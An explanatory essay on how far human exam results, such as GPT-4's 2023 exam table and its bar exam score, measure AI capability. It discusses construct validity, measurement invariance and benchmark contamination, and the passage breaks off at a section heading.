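# What Human Exam Results Show About AI Capability

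## What an exam score means for a person, and what changes when a machine sits the exam

An exam benchmark is a test written for people, or in the style of one, that researchers give to an AI model and score. The practice spread with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they read and produce text and so can attempt almost any written exam. In March 2023 OpenAI published a table of exam results for its model GPT-4 alongside human percentiles, and other developers followed with their own tables. Models have since taken bar exams, medical licensing exams, university entrance exams and mathematics olympiads. Most readers have taken exams and have a fair idea of what sort of person does well in them, which makes the scores easy to grasp. This familiarity also makes it easy to read too much into the scores, because what a score means for a person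 depends on many things the exam paper doesn't include.

### What exams are for

An admissions test is a forecasting tool. The SAT, which dates from 1926, samples an American school leaver's reading, writing and mathematics so that a college can estimate how the applicant will do in courses months or years later. *Assessment for Admission, Placement, and Outcomes in Higher Education* (Camara, Liu and Mattern, 2025) lists further uses that the test's makers endorse, such as placing students in courses and awarding scholarships, and several that they do not, such as screening job applicants and ranking institutions. The forecasts are reasonably good. A faculty task force at the University of California concluded that test scores were the single best predictor of academic success there, and expected that without the tests the average admitted student would earn lower first-semester grades and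 be less likely to graduate. The university dropped the tests anyway, amid the pandemic, a lawsuit and long-running objections about fairness. Camara, Liu and Mattern all work for testing organisations, but they also report that several selective universities, including Dartmouth and Yale, went back to requiring scores and cited their own research showing that scores predict academic success.

Licensing exams have a different purpose, which is to protect the public from harm. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes a licence as a government's permission to practise an occupation, which an applicant usually earns through education, supervised experience, and one or more exams that demonstrate minimum competence. A licensing exam therefore sets a minimum standard, and a candidate who passes by forty marks gets the same licence as one who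 passes by one.

The rest of the licensing process covers what the exam leaves out. For American lawyers, *Admission to Practice Other Requirements* (2024), a guide from Temple University's law school, lists a character and fitness requirement alongside the bar exam, with a background investigation in every jurisdiction. The American Bar Association's *bar exams* page says this is because a licensed lawyer can do substantial harm. *Bar Examinations and Bar Passage*, by Kane and Mroch of the National Conference of Bar Examiners, acknowledges that the exam cannot realistically test everything an entry-level lawyer needs, and that passing is not enough to show that someone will be competent in all situations. The study *Building a Better Bar* goes further, saying that in more than a century of bar exams the profession has never agreed on an evidence-based definition of minimum competence, so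 nobody can tell whether the exam measures it.

A model that passes the bar exam has neither the degree nor the clean background check that a new lawyer normally has in addition to a pass.

### The vocabulary of testing

To testing specialists, a *construct* is an ability, such as legal competence, that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. *Construct validity* is how far a score reflects the construct rather than something else. Long word problems lower a mathematics exam's construct validity, because a weak reader who is good at mathematics will do badly. *Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts later performance, as SAT scores forecast college grades.

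A *percentile* is the percentage of a group of test-takers who scored lower, so a candidate at the 90th percentile did better than 90% of the group. The *norm group* is the group used for the comparison, such as everyone who took the SAT in a given year. The choice of norm group matters because a candidate who outscored 90% of all test-takers might outscore only 60% of a group that excludes repeat takers.

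Testers call a question an item and measure *item difficulty* by the share of test-takers who answer it correctly. An item that 30% of people get right is harder than one that 80% get right. Difficulty therefore depends on both the question and the group taking the test, and the same items can rank differently in difficulty for a different group.

### How a model comes to an answer

A language model is a very large set of numbers used to calculate, from a stretch of text, the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers start with random numbers and adjust them, over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code, until the model's predictions come close to the text that actually followed. The numbers come to encode facts, turns of phrase and methods of solving problems, mostly without any record of where they came from. Further training shifts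 the model towards answers that people rate highly and solutions that a program can check, such as a correct result in mathematics. During an exam the numbers usually stay fixed. The software runs the model on the text of the question, adds one token to that text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Recent models often generate a long stretch of working before giving a final answer. Because the software commonly picks each token partly at random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

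A model differs from a human candidate in several ways that affect what the score means. The most obvious is how much it has read. A medical student may meet a rare disease in one lecture, while a model's training text may hold thousands of descriptions of it. A question about that disease therefore separates diligent students from idle ones but may not separate any models.

A model's training data may also contain the exam questions or close variants of them, which researchers call *contamination*. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that several conditions for a valid test depend on who takes it, and that one of them, the independence of the test from the test-taker, fails when the training data contain the items. The score may then reflect memorised answers. *What is the right way of assessing AI?*,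 an essay from the assessment company No More Marking, compares this to a person seeing the paper the night before, for which any exam board would disqualify them. The comparison is a little severe, since students legitimately practise on past papers. Exposure can range from the exact question with its answer to a textbook chapter on the topic, and outsiders can seldom inspect the training data to find out what the model saw.

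Fatigue and nerves can affect a person's score but not a model's. A person has one morning to take the exam, under a time limit meant partly to reward fluency. A model can take the same exam a hundred times, with no memory of earlier attempts.

The tester also has to decide how the model will sit the exam. *Elicitation* means the choices about prompts, tools, attempts and thinking time that affect how much of its ability a model shows. One tester may allow a single quick answer, while another may allow a calculator, long working and a majority vote over many tries, and both will report the result as "the model's score". A careless set-up can make a model look worse than it is, and a generous one can produce a result that no ordinary user would get.

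The last difference is the pattern of strengths, which has been measured. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models, from the small Llama 2 to GPT-5, on 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, each field-tested on more than 300 medical students. For 75.6% of the questions, about nine in ten models or more answered correctly. Among the third that students had found hardest, the figure was 70.4%, so a question's difficulty for students made almost no difference to whether the models got it right. It made more difference on SAT mathematics, where the figures were 54.6% for all questions and 32.2% for the hardest third.

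They also ranked the questions by difficulty for each group and correlated the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.13 for the medical questions and 0.39 for the SAT mathematics questions. The medical figure is low partly because of a ceiling effect, since most models answered most questions correctly, which left little difference in difficulty to rank. The mismatch was almost entirely on questions that were hard for students but easy for models. Of the medical questions easiest for students, there was none that most models failed.

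*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, a 2026 paper on using models as stand-in examinees, reports that models keep much of the human order of question difficulty on some other exams and far less of it on others. It also reports that ten models systematically underestimated how hard the questions were on a Brazilian national exam of 1,031 questions. If these findings are right, an examiner could replace hard recall questions with reasoning questions that are equally hard for people, and greatly change a model's percentile while human results stayed roughly the same.

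### When equal scores mean the same thing

Psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, has a condition for comparing scores across groups. *Measurement invariance* is the property that test items relate to the underlying ability in the same way in two groups, so that equal scores mean the same thing. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, take the formal version from the psychometrician William Meredith:

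F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability)

X stands for the answers, F for their probability distribution, and the vertical bar for "given". The condition requires that candidates of equal ability have the same chances on each question, whichever group they come from. The groups themselves may still differ in ability.

A hypothetical exam meant to measure skill at settling contract disputes has two questions. The first asks for the deadline for suing under a well-known statute. The second describes a new dispute in which two clauses conflict, and asks who owes what. A trainee lawyer and a model each score one out of two. The trainee forgets the deadline but works out the dispute, while the model gives the deadline, which thousands of web pages repeat, and gets the dispute wrong.

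Now suppose we could see the ability itself, as the share of new disputes that a candidate settles correctly, and suppose the chances of a right answer were these:

| Candidates | Deadline question | New dispute | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who settle 60% of new disputes | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Models that settle 60% of new disputes | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.59 |
| Models that settle 11% of new disputes | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.10 |

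The people and the models that settle 60% of disputes have the same ability but different chances of answering the deadline question correctly, so invariance fails. As a result, a person who averages 1.10 settles most disputes, while a model with the same average fails at nearly all of them. The deadline question was sensible for people because those who remember deadlines have usually spent years on cases. The error can also go the other way, since a question that depends on a diagram would understate the ability of a model that cannot take in images.

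In practice nobody can see the ability, so statisticians work with a model of it. In the simplest version, the answer to question *i* is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the ability, αᵢ a baseline for that question, λᵢ (the "loading") the strength with which ability shows up in the answer, and εᵢ noise. Researchers estimate the baselines and loadings separately in each group, and if they differ by more than chance would allow, they reject invariance in its strong form. For the models in the invented exam, the deadline question has a very high baseline and a loading near zero.

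Sühr and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on a personality questionnaire. One item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Open-mindedness therefore explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers to this item and about 6% in GPT-4's. However, the comparison concerns personality rather than knowledge or skill, and it treats repeated runs of one model as though they were a population.

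That second difficulty is also serious for exams. Invariance is a relation between groups, and it is unclear which models make up the group. A public leaderboard may list thousands of models, many of them variants of the same few originals.

### From the score to the job

Someone who concludes that a model could do a lawyer's work because it passed a bar exam is making three inferences: that the score reflects knowledge, that the knowledge brings skill on new problems, and that the skill carries over to performance at work.

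An exam tests only a sample of what a candidate might know. No More Marking quotes the Harvard testing scholar Daniel Koretz, who says test scores "reflect a small sample of behavior" and are valuable only so far as they support conclusions about the larger domain. Two hundred questions stand for the thousands an examiner might have asked. Locked papers and fresh questions protect this sample when people sit the exam. When a model sits it, contamination can spoil the sample because exam questions have appeared in the training data, and poor elicitation can hide knowledge the model has.

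A person's knowledge is evidence of their skill on new problems because of how people learn. It is hard to learn a lawyer's stock of rules without working through many cases, so knowing the rules is a fair sign of the skill. A model might acquire the knowledge without the skill, so the skill has to be tested separately. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on tasks in small invented languages, which they could not have met in training. Its main claim, for which it presents evidence, is that models abstract from meaning and do not merely repeat word patterns. Yet models that did well on established reasoning benchmarks found the tasks difficult. One explanation is that the new tasks measure something other than reasoning. According to the paper, it is more likely that at least some of the established benchmarks lack construct validity. It cites earlier work in which models'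 results fell after researchers made controlled changes to school mathematics problems. Both findings show that a high score on familiar problems does not establish how well a model solves new ones, though neither shows that models cannot solve them.

Most of what a job involves goes beyond having the right skills. A client describes the wrong problem, a document is missing, the matter drags on for months, and somebody has to notice a mistake before it does harm. Exams mostly leave out these difficulties because they would make marking impossible. People learn to deal with them through supervised practice. No More Marking would prefer to treat models the same way, giving them the job for a few months on probation to see how they do. Such a trial can count in a machine's favour as easily as against it. The company uses AI to spot blank pages that teachers have uploaded by accident, and finds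 it quicker and more accurate than people.

### Two readings of the same scores

There is a respectable tradition of treating exam scores as evidence of broad ability. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain it. AI models show the same pattern more strongly. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined 19 models on five tests covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 60% in typical human data. The figure was still 77% after removing the trend over time, a check on whether the pattern arose only because newer models are better at everything. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM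 Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a figure of 75% in a larger analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

If this reading is right, results across a range of exams matter much more than a result on any one of them. A model that does well in law, medicine and mathematics will probably do well on other tests too, including ones nobody has written yet.

It is unclear what the general factor consists of. Krakauer warns that models share much of their training text, that developers tune them against known benchmarks, and that the samples are small. The factor also seems to have weakened after models specialised for reasoning appeared in late 2024, though that estimate rests on four models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) finds that the dominant factor in a large set of leaderboard results looks like a proxy for model size. I don't think this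 refutes the general factor if larger models really are better at most things.

Scale would then be a cause of broad ability rather than a competing explanation. Ilić and Gignac offer a more cautious version of the broad reading in a 2024 study, which Krakauer summarises. They found a strong general factor across 591 models but called it achievement instead of intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they saw little evidence that the models could reason through new problems.

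The opposing view is that a human test has no established meaning for a machine, because its makers chose the questions, set the scale and checked the predictions using people. Sühr and colleagues argue that a model's score has no agreed interpretation until someone repeats that work for models, and they want researchers to build tests specifically for AI. They can hold this view without thinking that models are weak. They accept that benchmarks can rank models usefully, but object to treating the result as a measurement of a human trait.

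Much of the disagreement depends on whether a model is being compared with other models or with people. Correlations among models support the claim that one model is better than another. But a percentile compares a model with a group of people, and correlations among models can't establish how that comparison comes out, however many there are.

Freiesleben takes a position between the two. Readers will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend, so it makes sense to start from the best theory of human abilities and check whether the relations it predicts also hold for models. If those relations don't hold, either the tests or the theory must change. Practical uses need a similar check. Anyone who wants to use reasoning scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms has to check that models with higher scores do that task better.

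## GPT-4's exam table of March 2023

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it made human exam results a large part of its case for the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a table of 34 results, from the American bar exam to three levels of sommelier theory, with scores for GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method, so outsiders had little besides such results to judge it by.

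The selection below includes the LSAT, which American law schools use for admissions, and the GRE, which graduate schools use. School students take Advanced Placement (AP) exams for college credit. The AMC 10 is a school mathematics contest, and Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests and rates the contestants.

| Exam | GPT-4 | Percentile | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Reading and Writing | 710 / 800 | 93rd | 670 |
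| SAT Math | 700 / 800 | 89th | 590 |
| LSAT | 163 | 88th | 149 |
| GRE Verbal | 169 / 170 | 99th | 154 |
| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 | 54th | 4 |
| AP Biology | 5 / 5 | 85th to 100th | 4 |
| AP English Literature | 2 / 5 | 8th to 22nd | 2 |
| AMC 10 | 30 / 150 | 6th to 12th | 36 |
| Codeforces rating | 392 | below 5th | 260 |

Some percentiles are ranges because many candidates share a score. About 15% of AP Biology candidates get a 5, so a 5 only places a candidate somewhere in the top 15%. The best-known result was a bar exam score that OpenAI put near the 90th percentile. *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance* (2024) later found that this percentile was inflated.

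GPT-4 was weakest at essays and puzzles. It got the same scores as GPT-3.5 on the GRE essays and both AP English exams. In AP English Literature, it earned 73% of the marks on the multiple-choice questions and 39% on the essays.

### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI used the most recent publicly available official past papers, or bought practice exams in study books from 2022 and 2023. For most multiple-choice sections, it collected two papers, adjusted its prompts on one, and ran the model once on the other, held-out paper for the final score. This is good practice because adjusting the prompts on the held-out paper would have raised the score without improving the model. Two exams, a biology olympiad semifinal and a set of 1,080 medical questions, had no second paper for practice, so OpenAI reused the settings it had worked out on AP Biology.

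Each multiple-choice question came after a *few-shot prompt*, a text that opens with worked examples. The art history prompt, for instance, began with five questions, each followed by an explanation and the letter of the correct answer. The model then generated an explanation for the new question, and the software extracted the answer from that explanation.

OpenAI ran each written question only once and made no adjustments, because expert marking was slow. One or two contractors with experience of marking such essays graded each essay, and OpenAI marked the other written answers against the official guidelines. Staff also described any diagrams in the written questions in words, and human candidates don't get such descriptions.

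Turning marks into official scores took some approximation. The SAT conversion came from a chart for a sample paper on a test-preparation site, and the AP conversion from calculators on a study site. The GRE has a simple formula:

score = 130 + 40 × (share of questions correct)

GPT-4 got 39 of the 40 verbal questions right, for a score of 169. On the quantitative section it got 33 right, for a score of 163. Without access to the images it got 27 right and scored 157, which lowered it from the 80th percentile to the 62nd. Because GPT-4 took each exam only once, a few lucky or unlucky answers could change its percentile a lot.

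GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392 is an average across simulated contests. OpenAI gave the model ten attempts at each problem in ten recent contests, and simulated each contest 100 times to find where its rating would settle. In about half of the simulations, the model solved nothing and ended with a rating of zero, which lowered the average. Its best rating for a single contest was around 1,300.

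OpenAI also disclosed several slips. A bug had cut answers short on the mathematics contests, so OpenAI fixed it and ran those papers again. It had also extracted answer letters in two slightly different ways, which it thought made little difference, and had used versions of the model from three different dates. None of this looks like an attempt to flatter the model, since a developer trying to do that would probably have left out the AMC 10.

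### A guesser's score on the AMC 10

The AMC 10 has 25 questions with five options each. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs it, prints the marking rule on the front of the paper. In MAA's *2022 AMC 10 B Problems* (2022) a right answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing. Two simple strategies therefore have these results:

- guessing every answer: 25 × 1/5 × 6 = 30 points on average
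- leaving every answer blank: 25 × 1.5 = 37.5 points

GPT-4 scored 30, which is five right answers. A student who handed in a blank paper would have beaten it by 7.5 points.

Under this rule, answering a question raises a student's expected score only if the chance of being right is above 25% (1.5 ÷ 6). An older MAA manual, from when a blank earned 2.5 points, advised students to leave a question blank unless they were fairly sure of the answer. OpenAI's procedure took a letter from the model for every question, so it did not test the model's ability to recognize when it didn't know the answer, which is part of what the contest tests.

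A 25-question exam is a small sample. Guessers get five right on average, with a standard deviation of two, so most of them score between 18 and 42. GPT-4 without the images scored 36, as did GPT-3.5, and for practical purposes these are all the same result. On the AMC 12, the version for older students, GPT-4 scored 60, or ten right, which a guesser manages less than 2% of the time. This pair of scores would be strange for a student, because the AMC 12 includes trigonometry and advanced algebra, which MAA keeps out of the AMC 10. Luck probably explains some of the gap. On the two exams together, GPT-4 got 15 of 50 right, against 10 for an average guesser.

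On SAT Math, meanwhile, GPT-4 got about 51 of 58 questions right. Together, the two results make it hard to say what "good at maths" meant for this model.

The percentiles exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The SAT has a broad norm group, while many AMC 10 candidates enter because they like mathematics, and MAA invites at least the top 2.5% of them to the next round. A student at the 89th percentile on the SAT could easily be in the lower half of that group. But a score at guessing level is poor in any norm group. Someone who gets 51 of 58 SAT questions right can usually do the opening questions of an AMC 10. One on the 2022 B paper is to find the time of a donkey's 700th hiccup if it hiccups every five seconds, starting at 4:00. The only difficulty is noticing that 700 hiccups have 699 gaps between them.

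The most likely explanation is that SAT Math rewards standard methods on familiar types of question, and the web has many such questions with worked solutions. Contest questions often need simpler mathematics, but the candidate has to find the method. In people the two skills tend to go together. GPT-4's score of 700 was good evidence that it could apply school methods, but not that it could find a method itself. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, described a similar result to VentureBeat in 2023, from an examination in which language models failed very elementary mathematics problems written in ordinary language.

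OpenAI had added part of two sets of mathematics problems to the training data, one of school word problems and one of competition problems, so lack of exposure does not obviously explain the weak mathematics results. The test set-up may partly explain them. OpenAI's published sample prompt limited each explanation to 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and later models that generate much longer working do very well in mathematics competitions.

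### Where the exam ability came from

OpenAI gave the multiple-choice questions to both the base GPT-4 model, which had only learned to predict text (*pre-training*), and the finished model, which had also been trained on people's ratings of its answers (*post-training*). The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed more, in both directions. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7% and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, but each exam had only 30 to 60 questions, so much of that change could be noise.

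OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pre-training, and the evidence for this is fairly strong on multiple-choice questions. Ratings from thousands of people had apparently taught the model little law or biology that it hadn't already learned from text. OpenAI did not compare the base and post-trained models on essays, because base models are bad at following instructions and the comparison would have been unfair. Developers have since put far more effort into training models on problems with checkable answers, so post-training may now add more than it did then.

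The comparison does not show what kind of ability pre-training produced. A model that had learned contract law from textbooks and one that had memorised past papers would both do well before any post-training. Telling them apart requires checking whether the exam questions were in the training data.

### Three strings of fifty characters

OpenAI checked for contamination after training, by searching for pieces of each exam question in the pre-training data. The check had four steps:

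1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the exam question and from the training data, leaving letters and numbers.
2. Pick three strings of 50 characters at random from the question, or use the whole question if it is shorter than that.
3. Flag the question if any of the three strings appears in the training data.
4. Calculate the exam score again without the flagged questions, and report the lower of the two scores.

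Suppose an exam has this question (an invented one):

> A baker sells 48 loaves on Monday and 25% more on Tuesday. How many loaves does she sell on the two days together?

And suppose a website in the training data has this one, with a full solution:

> A florist sells 48 roses on Monday and 25% more on Tuesday. How many roses does she sell over the two days?

Both problems have the answer 108, reached by the same two steps. With spaces and symbols removed, the longest string they share is "esonMondayand25moreonTuesdayHowmany", which is 35 characters. The check requires a match of 50 characters, so it cannot flag the baker problem, whichever three strings it picks.

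OpenAI acknowledged this weakness, writing that a small difference between the exam and the training data could hide a match. It also wrote that the check could flag questions wrongly because it ignored the answers and sometimes the multiple-choice options. OpenAI did not check the post-training data, reasoning that it was small enough to be unlikely to contain any particular question.

*The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, a critique from 2023, adds that three strings cover very little of a long question. A bar exam question may contain 1,500 different strings of 50 characters. If a web page quotes enough of it to match a fifth of those strings, three randomly chosen strings will all miss the match about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). These misses matter less over a whole exam. If twenty bar questions had each had a fifth of their strings in the training data, the chance of flagging none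 of them would be less than one in half a million. OpenAI flagged none, which is decent evidence against wholesale copying of the bar exam but very little evidence about reworded copies.

On other exams the check flagged a good deal, about 13% of all questions by the critique's count. OpenAI published GPT-4's results separately for flagged questions and the rest:

| Multiple-choice section | Share flagged | Correct, flagged | Correct, the rest |
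|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature | 82% | 76% | 60% |
| AP English Language | 53% | 58% | 48% |
| LSAT | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 71% | 88% |
| SAT Reading | 23% | 92% | 90% |
| Medical self-assessment | 19% | 73% | 75% |

GPT-4 did worse on the flagged questions about as often as it did better, so OpenAI inferred that contamination had little effect on the results. On the LSAT, GPT-4 scored 163 with the flagged questions and 169 without them, and the table gives the lower score.

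The inference is weaker than it looks. The flagged questions may have been harder or easier than the others, and according to the critique, an LSAT with 39% of its questions missing can't be treated as an LSAT, because nobody has calculated percentiles for such a test. Some AP English Literature questions may also have been flagged only because they quote published poems and novels, which could have been in the training data without the exam. The most serious problem is that a question stays in the "clean" group if the training data contained only a reworded copy of it. If such copies helped the model, they would have raised its score on the clean questions too, so the comparison could show no gap even if contamination mattered a great deal.

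### Problems from before and after September 2021

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the best-known criticism of the table, *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, soon after it appeared. They argued that OpenAI may have tested the model on data it was trained on. They also raised an objection they considered more fundamental, that exams for people are the wrong way to compare people with machines.

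Narayanan and Kapoor supported the charge of contamination with problems from Codeforces, which are dated. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021. Horace He, an engineer, had found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September and none of those from after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it could also produce a link to the contest the problem came from, even though it had no internet access.

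Such a sudden drop is hard to explain without memorisation, since easy problems did not become much harder in a week. The drop does not cast doubt on the Codeforces rating in OpenAI's table, because OpenAI used recent contests, which is presumably why the rating was so low. Narayanan and Kapoor worried about all the other rows, because nobody could sort those exams' questions by date in the same way, so a similar drop could have gone unnoticed. They called the three-string check "superficial and sloppy" and suggested measuring how close two texts are in meaning instead, though they admitted that nobody can say objectively how close is too close.

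OpenAI's defenders had three replies. The first was that OpenAI reported the lower of the two scores, which was a sensible precaution but helps only with questions that the check flagged. The second and better reply was the bar exam. According to the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, GPT-4 took all sections of the July 2022 exam, which dates from ten months after the main training cutoff. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted that this exam seemed to be new to GPT-4. The training data did contain a small amount of later text, but that text was very unlikely to include many of the exam's questions. Third, Microsoft and OpenAI tested GPT-4 on paywalled questions for the American medical licensing exam, and it again did well. Narayanan and Kapoor added this result to their article and accepted that it made memorisation less likely.

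GPT-4 had plainly memorised some programming problems, and it also did well on professional exams that it had probably never seen. These findings are compatible because a puzzle with one short solution is easy to memorise and hard to solve by analogy, while a new law question about negligence resembles thousands of old ones.

### What later searches found

In 2023 the argument about reworded questions was mostly conjecture. Researchers have since tested it on models and collections of text that they can inspect.

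Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for 46 terabytes of web text and looked up the questions of 24 benchmarks. They too used strings of 50 characters, but took one starting at every word instead of three at random. For each question they calculated

η = (strings found in the web text) ÷ (all strings in the question)

and called the question "dirty" if η was at least 80%. One of the benchmarks was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that includes professional law and medicine. In one large collection of web text, 27.7% of the MMLU questions they sampled were dirty. OpenAI's estimate for MMLU in GPT-4's training data had been about 0.6%. The two teams searched different data, so this doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about the three-string method. On the other hand, AGIEval, a benchmark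 made from real admission and qualification exams, never went above 4% in any of the collections. New tests leak fast. By January 2025 three of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest were already on the web in this form.

Finding reworded copies requires a different kind of search. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for them in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question, whatever the wording. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the Codeforces problems they examined. When they ran OpenAI's 2023 check on the confirmed duplicates, it caught 6.5% of the Codeforces ones and 0.3% of the Python ones. Methods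 from other developers did no better, and all of them together caught 11% and 0.6%.

They also measured how much such duplicates help. They reworded half of a set of reasoning puzzles in story form and mixed the reworded versions into training data at about the rate they had found in real training data, four in every 10,000 examples for each puzzle. Three small models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained on clean data, even on the half of the puzzles that had no reworded copies. For one of the three, part of the gap came from the model trained on clean data getting worse. On a set of logic puzzles, reworded copies barely helped, and one kind lowered scores.

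Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2023 that having any exam questions in the training data might inflate estimates of how useful a model is, because any two bar exam questions are more like each other than either is like a lawyer's work. Spiesberger and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Training on copies of some questions raised scores on the rest of the same test but mostly not on related tests. The evidence is limited, because the model was close to guessing on the test they compared with the story puzzles. In programming, the gains did carry over to a second test, which looks more like ordinary learning. The researchers warn against reading their work as a debunking and conclude that the gains on benchmarks are partly shallow but not illusory.

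Other researchers have tested for contamination by rewording exam questions and measuring how the score changes. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models lost 7 percentage points on average when MMLU questions referred to things indirectly, and almost 20 points in law and ethics. These figures come from 100 questions across six subjects, so the ones for single subjects are rough. The drop may also have a cause other than contamination. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases where a model failed the original wording but got a paraphrase right, which memorising the original can't explain. Some of what looks like contamination is therefore sensitivity to wording. But if that were the only cause, we would expect rewording to help about as often as it hurts, unless the indirect versions were harder.

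Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat these tests on GPT-4's training data. If the later results are a fair guide, some scores in the table were probably too high by several points, perhaps more in law. Correcting them would change a few percentiles but would not erase GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, which scored 110 points lower on SAT Math. GPT-3.5 was presumably trained on much of the same web text, so its scores may have been inflated too, although larger models tend to memorise more.

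Since 2023, developers have improved how they handle test questions that appear in training data. OpenAI removed such questions from the exams after training GPT-4. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models released in November 2026, reports that the developers searched for benchmark questions before training and removed the documents that matched. The search still depends on matching strings of words, and the paper states that this method will miss any question that someone has paraphrased or translated.

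### The wrong question

Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection would apply even if OpenAI's training data had contained none of the exam questions. They argued that the training data is so large that it always includes something close to the question, so a model can answer with shallower reasoning than a student needs. They concluded that its score is little evidence of the deeper skills that students go on to use at work. They thought the bar exam was an especially bad choice because it overemphasises subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at.

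Davis gave VentureBeat a good example of what exams leave out. Every biology student knows that an animal is born, lives for a while and dies, and that its lifespan depends partly on its species and partly on luck. People who run laboratories or farms need to understand this, but no examiner would bother to ask about it, so a biology exam doesn't show whether a model understands it.

The AMC 10 result supports this objection without assuming contamination. An admissions officer who sees a 700 on SAT Math can safely assume that the applicant can solve a word problem about the timing of a donkey's hiccups, but the same score did not justify that assumption for GPT-4.

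OpenAI did not claim that the scores showed GPT-4 could do these jobs. The first paragraph of its report describes the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". Narayanan and Kapoor also recognised that the objection has a limit, because shallow reasoning is enough for some real tasks. Finding out how many requires studying the work itself rather than exams. The two wanted researchers to study professionals doing their jobs with the help of AI, and pointed to two early examples, one on programmers using a coding assistant and the other on people using ChatGPT to write.

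## The bar exam: one score, several percentiles, and the work of lawyers

Few results in OpenAI's table got as much publicity as the bar exam score. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Illinois Tech, where one of the testers teaches law, called the score proof that AI could "perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". The score has held up fairly well, but the percentile has not, and researchers needed quite different studies to find out whether AI helps with legal work.

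### From 50% to 297 points

The Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which most American states use, takes 12 hours over two days.

| Part | What candidates do | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
| Multistate Essay Examination | six essays on legal problems | 3 hours | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test | two practical writing tasks | 3 hours | 80 |

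The pass mark is between 260 and 273 points, depending on the state, and 270 is enough in most. There is generally no minimum for any one part, so good multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays. The performance test, which counts for a fifth of the marks, is the part most like a junior lawyer's work. Candidates get a file of facts and a small library of legal sources, and have to write a document such as a memo using only those.

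A typical multiple-choice question describes a small dispute. In one published sample, a train has hit a man's car, and the railroad wants a neighbour to testify that the train always sounds its whistle, although she wasn't there that day. Her testimony is admissible as evidence of a routine practice. One of the wrong options is that she has no personal knowledge of the accident, which is true but irrelevant.

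In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) gave this part of the exam to GPT-3.5. They ran it 107 times with different prompts and settings, and the best combination got 50.3% right. Guessing gets 25%, and students average 68%. The model did noticeably better when the prompt asked it to rank its top three answers, and the researchers could not explain why. Extra training on 200 practice questions made it worse. They predicted that a model would pass this part within 18 months, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three months later.

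Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, tested the new model on all three parts. GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right and beat the student average in five of seven subjects. It was strongest in contracts, with 88% against the students' 70%, and fell behind them in constitutional law and torts. On about 15% of the torts questions it ranked the right answer last of the four. Its written answers averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance test, which gave this total:

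157 + 84 + 56 = 297

OpenAI's table gives a score of 298 because of a one-point difference on the multiple-choice part. ChatGPT got 213 on the same exam, well below the passing score in any jurisdiction.

Only the written questions came from the July 2022 exam. Contrary to the ABA Journal's report, Katz and colleagues took the multiple-choice questions from a practice exam, released in 2021, that reuses questions from earlier sittings. Half of the marks therefore came from questions older than the exam date suggested, which weakens the best argument against contamination. But the practice exam is for sale and not free online, which makes a leak less likely.

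### A chart from February

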